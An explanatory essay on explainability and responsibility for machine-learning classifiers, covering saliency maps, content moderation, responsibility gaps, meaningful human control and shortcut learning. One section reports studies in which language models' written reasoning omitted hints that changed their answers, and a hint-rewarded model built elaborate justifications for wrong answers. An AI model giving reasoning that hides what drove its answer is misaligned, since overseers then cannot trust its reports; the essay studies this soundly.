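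Raw maps like this look speckled, and one way researchers tidy them is to multiply each value by the pixel's brightness. A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so its product is zero whatever the network has learned. For a white digit on a black background, the map will therefore trace the digit even if the underlying values are random, and it looks convincing because it reproduces the original picture.

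Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, until none were left. A map that reflects the network's computation should then change completely. The plain calculus maps did change, as did those from the popular GradCAM method. But Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps for the randomized network as for the trained one. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and involves no training.

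In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so the network could only memorise them and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken this for the reasoning of a good classifier.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the tests prove. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one might both respond mainly to that object, so their maps would look alike even if the method worked. The researchers put two objects in each image and trained networks to label one and ignore the other. There, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from a random network's. Whether the method works therefore depends on the task, and a luggage officer has no easy way to know if it works for hers.

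Even a saliency map that passes every test shows only which parts of an image the network was sensitive to. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. If a developer published only the first, readers would think the network had found the dog's face and understood it.

### When a language model writes its own reasons

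Language models can write out their reasons in plain English, which seems to solve the problem. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a system that names the group a post targets and explains what the post implies before labelling it. This gives a human reviewer far more information than a score does. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of his talk, Dave Willner, a content moderation specialist, described a case in which a model's reasoning changed his mind about a decision. He could judge the argument by comparing it with the post and the policy, whether or not it described how the model had reached its answer.

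An overseer needs to know whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer, and researchers have tested this by planting hints. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two models multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a hint such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint affected the answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length is not a sign that reasoning is complete.

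In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to follow the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. It often produced an elaborate argument for the wrong answer instead.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the main experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that answer. On average, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure, but Young's hints were more explicit and he used a different judge to decide what counted as an acknowledgement. A second judging method raised the average to 82.6%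 on the same cases, so these percentages depend a lot on how researchers measure them.

Two of Young's other results matter more for moderation. The models' reasoning acknowledged a claim that the model had given the same answer before in 35.5% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and stolen answer keys in 79.4%. The influences that look ordinary were the most likely to be left out. A rough keyword count also found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in 28.6% of the final answers. A platform that sent users only the final answer would usually leave out the information they most needed.

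These tests are still quizzes with planted hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, much as an honest summary leaves things out. A model can also mention a hint that made no difference. The objection is fair, but it is less useful to a moderator than to a theorist. If an account's display name changed the decision, an explanation that discusses only the wording of the post leaves out what the moderator was looking for.

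Research on models that judge texts is closer to moderation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked language models to choose between two summaries and explain the choice. They kept the summaries the same and changed only the labels saying what kind of system had written each one, sometimes swapping the labels so that they were false. Both the choices and the explanations shifted towards the labels. The shift was much smaller when the model had to write down evidence with quoted passages, which it could not edit afterwards, and then score the summaries from those notes alone. A platform could use the same procedure for posts, though Tapwal and colleagues tested it only on summaries.

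*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models, four systems built for moderation and an older toxicity scorer on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur as an attack or in a reclaimed sense. None of the nine reliably matched these judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The comparison slightly disadvantages some of the moderation systems, which can only flag a post as harmful and were never asked about reclaimed words.

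Adding clear definitions of reclaimed and hateful use to the instructions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. This is discouraging for people whose posts are removed, because a company could respond to complaints by improving its written policy and end up giving users better explanations for much the same mistakes.

### Decisions that accuracy might not justify

Some critics would refuse to automate certain decisions even if the system were accurate and its reasons were good. In *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, Llansó (2020) argues against filters that check posts before they appear. Prior restraint is the legal term for requiring people to get an authority's approval before they publish. Many legal systems treat this as worse than punishment afterwards, partly because the public can read a published statement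 and judge whether the penalty was fair. When a filter blocks a post, only its author knows it existed. A more accurate filter blocks fewer posts by mistake, but everyone's posts still have to pass inspection before they appear.

The legal doctrine limits governments, but a private company can generally choose what it hosts. The argument therefore applies best when a law forces platforms to filter, and it doesn't cover classifiers that act only after a post is up. It also seems too strong as an absolute rule, since few people would want copies of a known child abuse video to appear first and be reviewed later.

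Companies usually reply that they have no choice. *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018) quotes Twitter's version of the argument, that at its size a one-in-a-million event happens 500 times a day. That implies 500 million posts a day. If a moderator could read 1,000 in a shift, reading them all would take half a million moderators.

In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), Gillespie treats that size as something companies chose. He writes that even if automation worked, "it is not clear that we should" use it. A company could grow more slowly, hire more people or let smaller communities run their own affairs. The calculation about moderators shows that a company can't combine half a billion daily posts, instant publication and human judgement on every post, but it doesn't show which of the three to give up. Giving up size or speed would have drawbacks for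 users as well as shareholders, though, and the case for keeping human judgement is weak for spam.

### Are people any easier to follow?

Human moderators are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), suspect that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge explains a sentence by describing her aims and beliefs, and nobody expects her to describe her brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should give explanations at the same level, and that regulators who demand the inner workings may be asking for more than is useful.

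Psychology supports the comparison. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites evidence that people may lack direct access to what shaped their judgements. They can give convincing reasons for a choice after an experimenter has secretly altered its outcome. A tired reviewer who deletes a post in ten seconds and then types "hate speech" as the reason may likewise not know what shaped the decision.

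Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is justified in two kinds of situation, and they apply this to automated transport. The Tempe crash shows why a double standard might be needed for cars. "It took her for a vehicle" is the sort of explanation a human driver might give, but it would not have led anyone to the rule that discarded her past positions, so engineers had to examine the design to fix the car.

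There are other reasons to treat human reviewers and classifiers differently. A classifier's bias affects every post on the platform, not just the posts one reviewer sees. Koskinen notes that scientists' thinking isn't fully transparent even to themselves, and that research communities cope with this by, for example, keeping records that colleagues can check. Courts and newsrooms have similar practices. A company that replaces people with a classifier may lose those checks without noticing.

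Classifiers are sometimes easier to check than people, however. An engineer can delete one word from a post, run the classifier again and see whether the score changes. Nobody can run the same test on a moderator, because the moderator will remember the first version.

### Which job needs reasons most

Of the three uses, content moderation is best suited to a requirement for reasons that people can check. The person who wrote the post has a direct interest in contesting the decision and usually has time to do so, and both sides can read the post and the rule that the reasons refer to. European users also have appeal rights under the Digital Services Act, and it is hard to write an appeal without knowing which rule the post allegedly broke. A useful reason would name the rule and quote the passage, and the company could test it by removing the passage and scoring the post again.

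A passenger whose suitcase is flagged mostly needs an officer to open it, which settles the matter better than an explanation would. Telling her exactly what set off the scanner could also help smugglers. The scanner's testers do need reasons, because their images could also contain a cue like the word "portable". In a car, nobody has time to check a reason before the brakes go on, so the demand is for readable designs beforehand and detailed logs afterwards.

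Even for posts, three of the four moderation systems that Chance and Chang tested produce no written reasons. A platform using one of those three would have to get the reasons it sends users from a person or a second model after the decision, and Rudin warns about this kind of explanation.

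## The case for keeping a person in control, and its critics

An explanation of how a classifier went wrong may not settle who, if anyone, is to blame. Some philosophers therefore give priority to keeping a system under the control of people who understand its limits and will answer for what it does. They fear that otherwise learning systems will cause more and more harm that is nobody's fault.

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave this worry its name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

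1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. The maker of a learning system doesn't fully determine what it will do, and neither the maker nor the operator can foresee it.
3. When such a system causes harm, there may be nobody with the knowledge and control that fair blame requires.
4. Society must either give up these systems or accept that some of the harm they do will be nobody's fault.

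Matthias didn't think giving them up was realistic, because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as traffic control or medical diagnosis.

### How makers lose control

The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does as long as it behaves as its operating manual describes, because knowing what the machine will do gives him control over it. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, because everybody knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

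A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.

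Much of this argument concerns machines that keep learning in use. Engineers usually train a luggage classifier and then install a fixed version, so the maker can test exactly what it sells. Matthias thought that even a fixed network reduces its maker's control, because engineers can find out what it has learned only by trying inputs on it. But this loss of control is smaller than with a machine that keeps learning, because the maker may still know how often the classifier misses a weapon, even without knowing which bags it will miss.

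In a footnote, Matthias says he thinks a statistic such as "97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best" doesn't help to settle who is responsible when a lift goes wrong, because it doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't. His critics think a known failure rate is the kind of knowledge that makes someone responsible, and much of the later dispute is about this disagreement.

Matthias also considers having an expert check every output. He discusses a program that detects lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and points out that if every machine came with an expert, nobody would need the machine. This is a good objection for a remote clinic or a car that has to brake within a second, but a poor one for an airport, where an officer already sits at the screen.

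### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. Each can arise in the three jobs:

- Culpability: a harm was avoidable, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. For example, a car maker, a sensor supplier and a software firm each make a reasonable choice, and the combination causes a car to hit a cyclist.
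- Moral accountability: people can no longer explain their own actions to one another. A moderator who upholds a deletion because the score was high can't tell the author what was wrong with her post.
- Public accountability: officials can't explain to the public what their institution does. An agency that screens luggage can't tell a parliamentary committee why its scanners flag so many bags on one route, because a contractor wrote the software and won't disclose how it works.
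- Active responsibility: the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't fulfil it. An engineer at a car company may believe that her job is to make the ride smooth and that safety belongs to another team. She may also know her duty perfectly well but be unable to resist the pressure to launch.

These problems are older than learning systems. Large organisations have always divided decisions among so many people that it is hard to say who did what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. On a platform, one team writes the rule against hate speech, a contractor labels the examples, engineers train the classifier and a manager sets the threshold. The platform can delete a post it should have kept even if none of these people did anything very wrong. An opaque classifier makes the error even harder to trace.

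A clearer explanation of the classifier would help with some of this, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci don't think it is enough. Engineers might fully understand a crash after months of analysis even though nobody could have predicted it. An explanation also isn't always necessary. If a manager puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, she is to blame for that decision even if the network remains opaque. New liability rules could ensure that victims receive compensation, but an engineer who thinks safety is another team's job might not change how they work.

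Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to care about the culpability gap in particular. People who can count on a good excuse have less incentive to be careful. Victims may also go without compensation. A public that wants someone to blame may settle on a scapegoat, such as an operator who had no fair chance to prevent the harm.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments widely agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing, and suggested that both could also apply to driverless cars.

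They reject the idea that having a person involved is enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but hardly controls it. They also deny that a person must always be present at the moment of action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later suggested that a driverless car might be under meaningful human control with nobody supervising it if it had its own lane, signs it could read and few surprises.

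The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. "System" here covers the software, the people who work with it and their procedures. The idea comes partly from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. They hold that a person is responsible for an action only if it came from a process that could have responded to good reasons for acting differently. A phobia, for example, can prevent someone from leaving the house even when they see an excellent reason to go.

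Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine this with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would change with the facts. Applied to a luggage check, this gives two tests:

- If the bag contained a bomb, the system would flag it.
- If the bag did not contain a bomb, the system would not flag it.

These tests are harder to pass than they look because the word "would" extends them to cases that haven't happened yet, such as bags that nobody has packed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of most wolf pictures. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The x-ray network that Rudin describes relied on the word "portable" in much the same way. No real classifier passes both tests for every possible case, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven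 accept that someone must decide how much responsiveness is enough for a given purpose.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may have too little control at the moment of the crash to be responsible for it then, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

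Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that this person must be able to carry out her role. This matters because an employee could understand a system perfectly and accept the blame for it, yet have no power to change or stop it.

### A bag wrongly cleared

Suppose a suitcase containing a thin sheet of explosive reaches an airport checkpoint. The software doesn't flag it, the officer glances at the image and clears it, and someone finds the explosive before the plane leaves.

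To apply the tracking condition, investigators would put the same explosive in other bags and check whether the software marked it. They might find that the software marks explosives with wires and misses those without, because nearly all the bombs in the training images had wires attached. It would then be responding to wires as the wolf classifier responded to snow. Screening is meant to keep explosives off planes, and the software's behaviour would not follow that purpose closely enough to meet the condition.

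But the condition applies to the whole checkpoint. If officers had the time and training to examine unmarked images properly, they could make up for the software's weakness. Here the officer took the missing mark to mean the bag was safe, so the checkpoint failed along with the software.

A single miss doesn't prove that tracking has failed. If the software catches 95 of every 100 explosive sheets in tests, this bag may have held one of the five it misses. Whether the checkpoint met the condition then depends on whether 95% was good enough, and the theory doesn't specify a required rate. Officials also have to decide which reasons count, because opening every bag would catch more explosives but delay passengers and reduce their privacy.

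Tracing could fail even if people had all the necessary knowledge between them. The engineer knows about the wires but assumes that officers examine every image for themselves. The officer knows she must answer for the bags she clears but thinks the software catches all explosives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern in the army, where programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They conclude that this leaves a responsibility gap, because nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

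The airport could close this gap by appointing a screening manager, showing her the test results for each type of explosive, and giving her the power to order more searches or switch the software off. If she ignored the poor results for thin sheets, the failure would trace back to her. If she acted sensibly on good evidence and a bag still got through, perhaps nobody would be to blame, but the checkpoint could still meet the tracing condition.

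The person in control wouldn't need to follow the network's calculations, since the condition concerns what the system can do and what effects it may have. The outside evidence of reliability that Durán wants would give her much of what she needs. But the role could still be too much for one person. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider, among other things, its accuracy, whether civilians might be nearby, whether her staff could switch it off in time and whether an enemy could take it over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently manage all this just because official procedures require it.

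Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee good results. A government that trains a classifier to delete criticism of its ministers could meet both conditions, because the system would respond to the government's reasons and it would be easy to say who should answer for it.

### Is there really a gap?

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) deny that losing control of a machine removes responsibility for what it does. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car at that moment, but he knew he might have a seizure, weighed that risk against his wish to drive, and decided to drive. He is therefore responsible for the injury, although he couldn't have known when or where the seizure would happen.

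They treat automated systems the same way. Someone who puts a self-driving car on the road doesn't know which cyclist it might hit, but she knows, or ought to know, that it might hit one. Another of their examples is an officer who gives a weapon to a child soldier. If the child kills civilians, the officer can't excuse himself by saying that children are unpredictable, because he knew that when he handed over the gun. Deploying a system known to fail unpredictably can likewise be blameworthy in itself.

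This is a good answer to Matthias's footnote about lifts. A security agency that buys a scanner knowing it misses 5% of explosive sheets can hardly claim to be surprised by a miss.

But knowing about a risk isn't enough to make someone blameworthy. Every driver knows she might hit a cyclist, yet few people would blame a careful driver if a cyclist fell in front of her car. The driver with epilepsy seems blameworthy mainly because we assume his risk was unreasonably high. If he hadn't had a seizure for ten years and his doctor had said he could drive, we would judge him much less harshly. Lauwaert and Oimann allow for this, because they use "responsible" to mean a proper candidate for punishment, who may deserve none. This definition makes their claim easier to defend but a less direct answer to Matthias, who asked whether blame would be fair.

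Their choice of culprit is also questionable. They mention designers and producers but call the user the "most obvious culprit", and they count the occupant of a self-driving car as a user. An owner who sends her car out in a snowstorm against the manufacturer's advice may well deserve blame. But a passenger in a driverless taxi knows almost nothing about its software and can't change it. The argument works much better against the company that runs the taxi, which knows a great deal about the software and can take the taxi off the road.

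Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the consequences, but they don't think it would necessarily be a serious problem. Society blames people partly to prevent a harm from recurring, and an engineer may be able to do that by repairing the system. Blame also shows respect for the victim, but a funeral does that too. Neither substitute seems complete, because engineers may search harder for a fault if someone has to answer for it, and a family can hold a funeral and still want to know why the car didn't brake.

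They also distinguish between having nobody to blame and not knowing how to divide the blame. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized near the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the designers hadn't fitted warning lights for the captain. Several people were at fault, and it was hard to decide how much blame each deserved.

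The Tempe crash looks much more like the ferry disaster than like Matthias's lift. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who believe in responsibility gaps, think that holding only the operator responsible is too simple. They also point to Uber, which tested unready technology on public roads, and to the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests because they hoped to attract technology companies. Someone who denies that such gaps exist could accept all of this.

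Other critics accept that the gap exists but don't find it troubling. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse although nobody is at fault. Simpson and Müller think society can accept such failures, including those of automated systems, if engineers have made the risk as low as technically feasible and have reduced it for each person as well as overall. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this leaves too much to engineers, who may sincerely believe they took every reasonable precaution when the public would disagree. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on other doctors' opinions.

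### From blame to control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone, and people can only have a reason to do what is possible. It must therefore be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the definition.

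The argument depends heavily on that definition. Matthias doesn't need to claim that blame is fitting, only that there is a harm for which nobody is to blame. That isn't contradictory, since nobody is to blame when lightning strikes a house. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call such a harm an accident.

They are more convincing when they explain why people see gaps in responsibility where there are none. After a terrible event, people are tempted to assume that somebody must deserve blame, even if everyone has a good excuse. People can also easily look only at whoever was closest to the harm. A man who sabotages your car is to blame for your crash even though he wasn't driving, and a negligent engineer may likewise be to blame when a car running their software hits a pedestrian years later. A company can also be blamed for handing decisions to a machine to escape blame.

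In their view, the real problem is a control gap, which exists when an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A car can't do this, but its makers can design it to behave as if it could, for instance by giving way to people wherever they cross the road. How closely the car must imitate moral control depends on how much risk to other people is acceptable.

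A drunk driver has a control gap from the moment he starts the engine, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A sober driver dazzled by the sun may hit someone without having a control gap. Uber's software had a control gap on every drive before the Tempe crash, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. That defect already needed fixing, even though there was not yet a death to blame anyone for.

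Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the duty to close such gaps to designers, manufacturers and regulators. They describe four ways to do it. Making the machine a full moral agent isn't an option for today's classifiers, but the other three are:

- Meaningful human control: train airport officers to understand the software's weaknesses and to overrule it.
- Safety engineering: add a separate braking system that doesn't depend on the main classifier.
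- Social control: let a car drive only on certain roads, or let a platform delete only spam automatically.

Veluwenkamp had earlier accepted the idea he now rejects. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), he described meaningful human control as the kind of control needed to avoid responsibility gaps. Two years later, he and Hindriks recommended it for closing control gaps, so he kept the remedy but changed how he described the problem.

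The new description has difficulties too. It depends on which risks are acceptable, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say only that the standard may be stricter for machines than for people. They also treat a blameless accident as a sign that the risk was acceptable, which doesn't help much when people disagree about whether anyone was to blame.

They also claim that a control gap in a machine will be due to a failure by the people who made or regulated it. That seems too sweeping, because the engineers behind Durán's imagined face detector, which failed once people wore masks, would have a fairly good excuse. If the detector caused harm, there could be a control gap with nobody to blame, which is close to what Matthias originally described.

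### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another approach is to settle who is responsible before the system starts work. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks discuss the philosopher Christian List's proposal that powerful organisations be allowed to operate in high-stakes settings only if they are set up so that others can hold them responsible. List would set a similar condition for automated systems, though a legal representative could answer for the system. Under such a rule, a taxi company would have to accept responsibility for its driverless cars' mistakes before putting any of them on the road.

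Part of the case for keeping a person in control is that choosing a method means accepting its results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the coin is random, so she can't blame it for the outcome. A platform that lets a classifier delete posts in its name is in much the same position. Matthias worried that it would be unjust to blame people for machines they couldn't control, but this is less of a concern if a company knowingly accepts responsibility in return for permission to operate.

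Accepting responsibility in advance works best for the duties to explain a mistake, apologise and put it right, and less well for settling blame. If a car crashes because of a defect nobody could have foreseen, the company's promise gives the victim's family someone to turn to, but it doesn't show that any engineer was careless. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that naming a legal representative doesn't reduce the shortfall in control. A company that has to answer for every crash has more reason to look for defects, although Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a rich company may simply pay and carry on.

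It also matters whether the responsible party is an organisation or a person. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assume that organisations can be moral agents, so people can blame both a company and its staff. The tracing condition, however, requires at least one human being. It makes sense to require a named person as well as the company, because a company can sincerely accept responsibility for its scanners while each employee assumes that a colleague is reading the test results.

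Matthias himself later tried to address the gap. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he proposed five criteria for purely legal responsibility, which would avoid questions about whether a machine has a mind.

### Where the disagreement matters

Three versions of the missed bag show how much of the dispute is about words. The table gives the answer each argument seems to imply.

| What people knew | Matthias | Lauwaert and Oimann | Veluwenkamp and Hindriks |
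|---|---|---|---|
| The maker knew that thin sheets got through and told nobody | The maker may be to blame for selling it without a warning | The maker is responsible | The maker is to blame for a control gap |
| Everyone knew that some bags would get through, but not which ones | A responsibility gap | Those who chose the scanner are responsible | It depends on whether the risk was acceptable |
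| Nobody could have foreseen this kind of failure | A responsibility gap | Possibly a responsibility gap | An accident, if everyone has a good excuse |

When the maker hid a defect, the maker is to blame under all three arguments. When nobody could have foreseen the failure, no one is to blame under any of them, and they differ mainly in what they call the situation. They disagree more when the failure falls within a known error rate. In those cases, it seems most sensible to ask whether the risk was acceptable. An agency that bought the best scanner available and trained its officers to watch for its weaknesses isn't to blame for every dangerous bag that gets through, but one that ignored a better scanner to save money might be.

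Philosophers who think responsibility gaps are real also differ on whether to use the systems that create them. Robert Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't deploy fully autonomous weapons, whereas Matthias thought society couldn't do without learning machines.

The choice of view matters more before anyone is hurt than afterward. If the main concern is finding a culprit, investigators can start after a crash. Anyone who accepts the tracing condition or the duty to close control gaps must act earlier, for example by finding out who at the airport has seen the error rates and whether that person can stop the machine.

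## Can failures be found before they cause harm?

A manager who can switch off a luggage scanner needs to know when to do so. Test scores help her only if they predict how the scanner will perform on bags outside the test, and often they don't. A classifier that scores well can still fail for several reasons, which call for different tests.

### Cues that stop working

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that perform well on standard tests but fail in harder conditions, such as real use. The wolf classifier that relied on snow and the x-ray network that used the word "portable" had both learned shortcuts.

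Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much a shortcut can inflate a score. They trained a network on chest x-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia cases made up 34.2% of the images from one system and only 1.2% from the other. On new images from those systems, the network scored 0.931 at telling pneumonia cases from other images, where 1 is perfect. On images from a third system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815.

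The hospital was a strong cue for pneumonia. A network trained to identify an image's source was right for more than 99.9% of images from the two original systems, and a rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia network within each system, where knowing the hospital is no help, it scored 0.805 and 0.733. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. The network did better in Indiana than networks trained at only one of the two systems, which scored 0.756 and 0.725 there, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so these figures are rough.

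Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When pneumonia was equally common in both systems, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on its own test images. When pneumonia was about ten times as common in one system, the network scored higher on its own test images but not on those from Indiana.

More data from the same places wouldn't have fixed this, because the cue predicts the right answer there. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems. Even models trained on images from a single region, which the researchers had expected to contain fewer misleading cues, did badly on images from elsewhere.

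Networks also seem to rely more on cues that are easy to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and Fel (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that a network's use of a cue depends on both how well the cue predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer produced it.

Newer models that handle both images and language have the same weakness. *PragMatch* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that such models answered questions about diagrams better than chance even after researchers removed the diagrams. The models must have used the wording of the questions or general knowledge, so a good score on those questions is weak evidence that a model can read a diagram. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that these models may also rely on the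 background when the object they are asked about is missing.

### When the inputs change

A classifier that has learned sensible cues can still fail when the cases it handles in use differ from those it was trained on. Sikar and colleagues distinguish several forms of this problem, which is called distribution shift. The inputs may change while the right label for each stays the same, as when a platform becomes popular in a new country. The right label may also change, as when a harmless word becomes a slur. Engineers may also train a model in one setting and install it in another, such as an airport with a different make of scanner.

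In *ALDI-ray*, Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025) used a public collection of luggage x-rays in three parts, each gathered during a different period. People can't easily see the differences between the parts. The researchers trained a detector on one part and tested it on another, in all six pairings. It scored between 31 and 46 out of 100, averaging 40.2, on a measure that rewards finding items and penalises false alarms. The paper gives no score for training and testing on the same part, so it is unclear how much switching parts lowered the score.

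The average rose to 56.4 when the detector also learned from unlabelled images from the new part. The score for knives rose from 16.5 to 41.4, but the score for one other category fell from 85.2 to 77.1. Better training methods probably account for some of the overall gain. Still, an airport with a new scanner could easily collect unlabelled images in its first week, retrain the detector, and then retest it on each type of item in case detection of any had become worse.

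The size of a drop also depends on the measure. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) describes a luggage detector whose score fell from 0.80 to 0.42 and 0.50 on two other x-ray collections, using a measure that requires a tight box around each item. On a more lenient measure, the drops were only 5.4 and 12.2 percentage points. A badly drawn box matters much less than a missed knife to an officer who is going to open the suitcase anyway.

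The kind of mistake a network makes matters too. If a self-driving car misclassifies a pedestrian as a cyclist, it will still allow for her moving, but it won't if it classifies her as a signpost. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, tested a network that labelled 91.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly but only 48.8% of a set from outside its training distribution. Standard training penalises calling a dog an aeroplane no more than calling it a cat. Olmo and colleagues asked 50 people which confusions seemed reasonable and trained another network to avoid the unreasonable ones. The second network was almost as accurate as the first, and on the unfamiliar photographs it made more of the mistakes that people could understand.

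### Familiar things in rare combinations

A training set may contain thousands of umbrellas and thousands of sunny days but hardly any umbrellas on sunny days. A model trained on it may then classify a sunny scene as rainy because it contains an umbrella. The woman pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe presented a similarly rare combination. Roadworks and stopped school buses also put familiar objects in unusual arrangements.

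Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a test for this problem. They searched 11,225 questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly for mistakes caused by a misleading feature, such as ski poles carried by someone who was only walking. For each suspected feature, they generated one set of pictures with it and one without. They kept the feature only if its presence lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 misleading features.

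OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0% of questions correctly on generated pictures with a misleading feature, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions. Random guessing would have scored 40.7%. A good average can therefore hide frequent failures on a particular kind of picture. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so the 50% doesn't show how often o3 fails in everyday use, and newer models may do better.

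Warning GPT-4o in its instructions to look out for misleading features raised its accuracy on these pictures from 42.9% to 58.1%. Training helped more, taking one small model from 35.2% to 78.4% on misleading features it had not seen before. But that model's overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that it had been using some of the same shortcuts to answer ordinary questions correctly.

Testers can't try every combination of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a street scene, such as whether it is raining or whether a lane is closed, can combine in more than a million ways.

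### Confident scores on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's confidence score may not drop when its input is unlike anything in its training set. In an experiment described in Communications of the ACM, Anh Nguyen and colleagues produced images that looked to people like abstract patterns or television static. Networks trained on ordinary photographs labelled them as cheetahs, armadillos and motorcycles, often with high confidence.

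A network's usual final step helps explain this. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each category's raw score, then divides each result by their total. Suppose a scanner's only categories are knife, bottle and laptop, with no option for "none of these", and it gives a strange toy raw scores of 5, 1 and 0. The powers are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so "knife" gets 148.4/152.1, or 97.6%. Raw scores of −1, −5 and −6 would also give 97.6%, because only the differences between the scores matter.

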